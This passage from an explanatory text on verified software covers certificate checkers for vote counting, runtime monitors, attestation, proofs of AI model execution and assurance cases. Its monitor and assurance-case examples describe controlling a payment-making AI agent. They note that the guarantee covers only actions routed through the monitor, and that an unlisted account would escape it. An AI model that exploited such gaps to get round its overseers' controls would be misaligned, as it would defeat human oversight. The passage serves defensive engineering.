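A's surplus is 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, shared among three ballots, so each passes on with a weight of 1/9. Two of them go to C and one to B. The checker checks every such step but doesn't have to compute the next one. Ghale and colleagues proved, down to the machine code, that their checker prints "Certificate OK" if and only if the certificate is valid, unless it runs out of memory.

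In tests on real elections in the Australian Capital Territory, the largest certificate, for 88,266 ballots and 40 candidates in 2008, took five and a half minutes to check. But 400,000 randomly generated ballots took about nine times as long as 100,000, so a national election would need a faster checker.

They also checked certificates from an unverified counting program. The program declared the right winners in all six contests, but the checker rejected two of the certificates and identified the line where each went wrong. The program had a subtle bug in how it eliminated candidates. Comparing only the winners would not have revealed this bug, which might have changed the result of a closer contest.

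A counter can be proven correct and also issue certificates. The proof gives officials good reason to expect that the program will produce a valid certificate on election night, and the certificate lets outsiders confirm that it did. The counter that Ghale, Goré and Pattinson presented in 2021 is one example. It can count 10 million votes for 40 candidates and 20 seats in 20 minutes, and took a newcomer to the proof tool about four months of work. By contrast, Büttner and colleagues' proven counter for the same voting method records its state each time a candidate reaches the quota, but only to help with the proof. The compiled program leaves this record out, so voters get no certificate for their own election.

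Like Horowitz's proofs, these certificates depend on the ballot records being correct. Officials must also publish every ballot, which can expose voters to threats. With 12 candidates, a vote buyer could demand a particular first choice and one of the 11! (about 40 million) possible orders for the rest, then look for that exact ballot in the published list. *Verifiable homomorphic tallying for the schulze vote counting scheme*, by Haines, Pattinson and Tiwari, describes a way to count encrypted ballots under the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. The count can be checked, and only the final tally is revealed. This removes the danger, but few voters can follow the cryptography it relies on.

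### Watching a program as it runs

A certificate of the whole result is impossible for some programs, but engineers can still state a rule that every run must follow. A runtime monitor is a small program that checks this rule as events happen.

Suppose an AI agent may make a payment only after a manager has approved it, and each approval covers one payment. The monitor keeps a list of unused approvals. When a manager approves payment 17, the monitor adds 17 to the list. When the agent tries to make payment 17, the monitor finds the entry, allows the payment and deletes the entry. If the agent tries to make the payment again, the monitor finds no entry and blocks the payment. As with the £1,000 limit on an agent's payments, engineers can often prove the monitor correct without verifying the agent, but the guarantee covers only payments that pass through the monitor. Auditors can also use the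 monitor's log to see which events it checked and against what rule.

A monitor can catch only violations that show up in a finite series of events. It can't catch a violation of the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, because the answer might still come. To make that rule checkable by a monitor, engineers have to replace "eventually" with a deadline.

Designers also have to decide what a monitor should do after a violation. Blocking a payment is usually safe, but a pacemaker has to keep running, so its monitor would need to switch to a simple backup program.

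### Tying the proof to the running program

A customer who receives a proven program still has to check that it is the one running. The first step is to check that the file the computer runs was compiled from the program's source code. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who compiles the published code with the same tools gets an identical file. They can compare the files by their hashes, short fingerprints that would almost certainly differ if even one bit had changed.

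Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the exact bytes of the compiled xv6 kernel, so the compiler is not part of their trusted computing base. The theorem does not cover the binary that a different compiler version would produce from the same source code.

The next step is attestation, in which a chip reports what software the computer has loaded. As each program loads, the chip updates a stored value:

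new value = H(old value, H(program)),

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program and on their order. A customer sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the stored value. The random number prevents the computer's owner from replaying an old answer. The customer then compares the value with the one that the proven software should produce.

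A dishonest supplier could still give one customer a special version with its own matching hash. A public log makes this harder to hide, because the supplier has to enter every version in a list that anyone can read and nobody can change without leaving evidence. A customer can confirm that a version is in a list of a million entries by checking about 20 hashes. But somebody has to read the log and ask about unexpected entries, since the log does not stop a supplier from publishing a bad version.

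Together these steps form a chain from the theorem to the machine, but it has weak points. Attestation usually shows what the computer loaded at startup, so it may miss an attacker who has since taken control of a running program. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key. Voters would find this chain no easier to follow than the proof, so it suits companies checking their suppliers better than it suits polling places.

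### Proving which model gave an answer

Attestation relies on trusted hardware. Cryptographic proofs of model execution aim to let a customer check an AI company's computation without it. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's parameters. When the customer sends an input x and receives an output y, the company also sends a proof that

y = f(x, w) for the parameters w in the commitment,

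where f is the calculation the model performs. To make the proof, the company's software translates the calculation into a very large set of equations and shows that all of them hold. The customer can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about w.

A proof of execution could reveal whether a company had substituted a cheaper model, or had let auditors test one model and given customers another. But the proof is just as valid if the model has misread the customer's scan. It certifies only that the answer came from a particular calculation, whereas the numbers −3 and 7 certified that 21 was the right answer. Testing and audit are still needed to judge how good the model is.

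The method also has practical limits. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the proof has to cover how the software made those choices. Some proof systems also depend on secret values that somebody must destroy after setup, so a company could repeat the mistake behind the Swiss shuffle flaw.

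### Putting the evidence in one argument

A buyer may have a theorem, a log, an attestation report and several audits, each about a different part of the system. An assurance case sets out how they support a claim about the whole system. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

For an AI agent that pays suppliers, the main claim might be that its mistakes cannot cost the company more than £1,000 a day. The case could divide this up as follows:

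| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate never passes more than £1,000 a day** | Machine-checked proof | The definition of a day, for example across time zones |
| **The proven gate is the one running** | Reproducible build and attestation | A compromise after startup |
| **The agent has no other way to spend money** | Audit of its accounts and passwords | An account that nobody listed |
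| **£1,000 is an acceptable loss** | Interviews with managers | Harm that isn't financial, such as a lost supplier |

The table shows that the theorem supports only one of the four claims. If the company later gives the agent a credit card, the third claim and the main claim both fail, even though the theorem still holds. An auditor can also challenge one row without redoing the others.

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is, and that safety work should instead look for ways the system could fail. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An independent review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because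 the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

Officials who approve a system without a written argument have the same bias and leave less for anyone to criticise, but a long, well-organised document can make a weak argument look thorough. A better safeguard is to pay a separate team to attack the case, for example by trying to spend £1,001 through the payment agent, and to keep the team's unanswered objections in the document.
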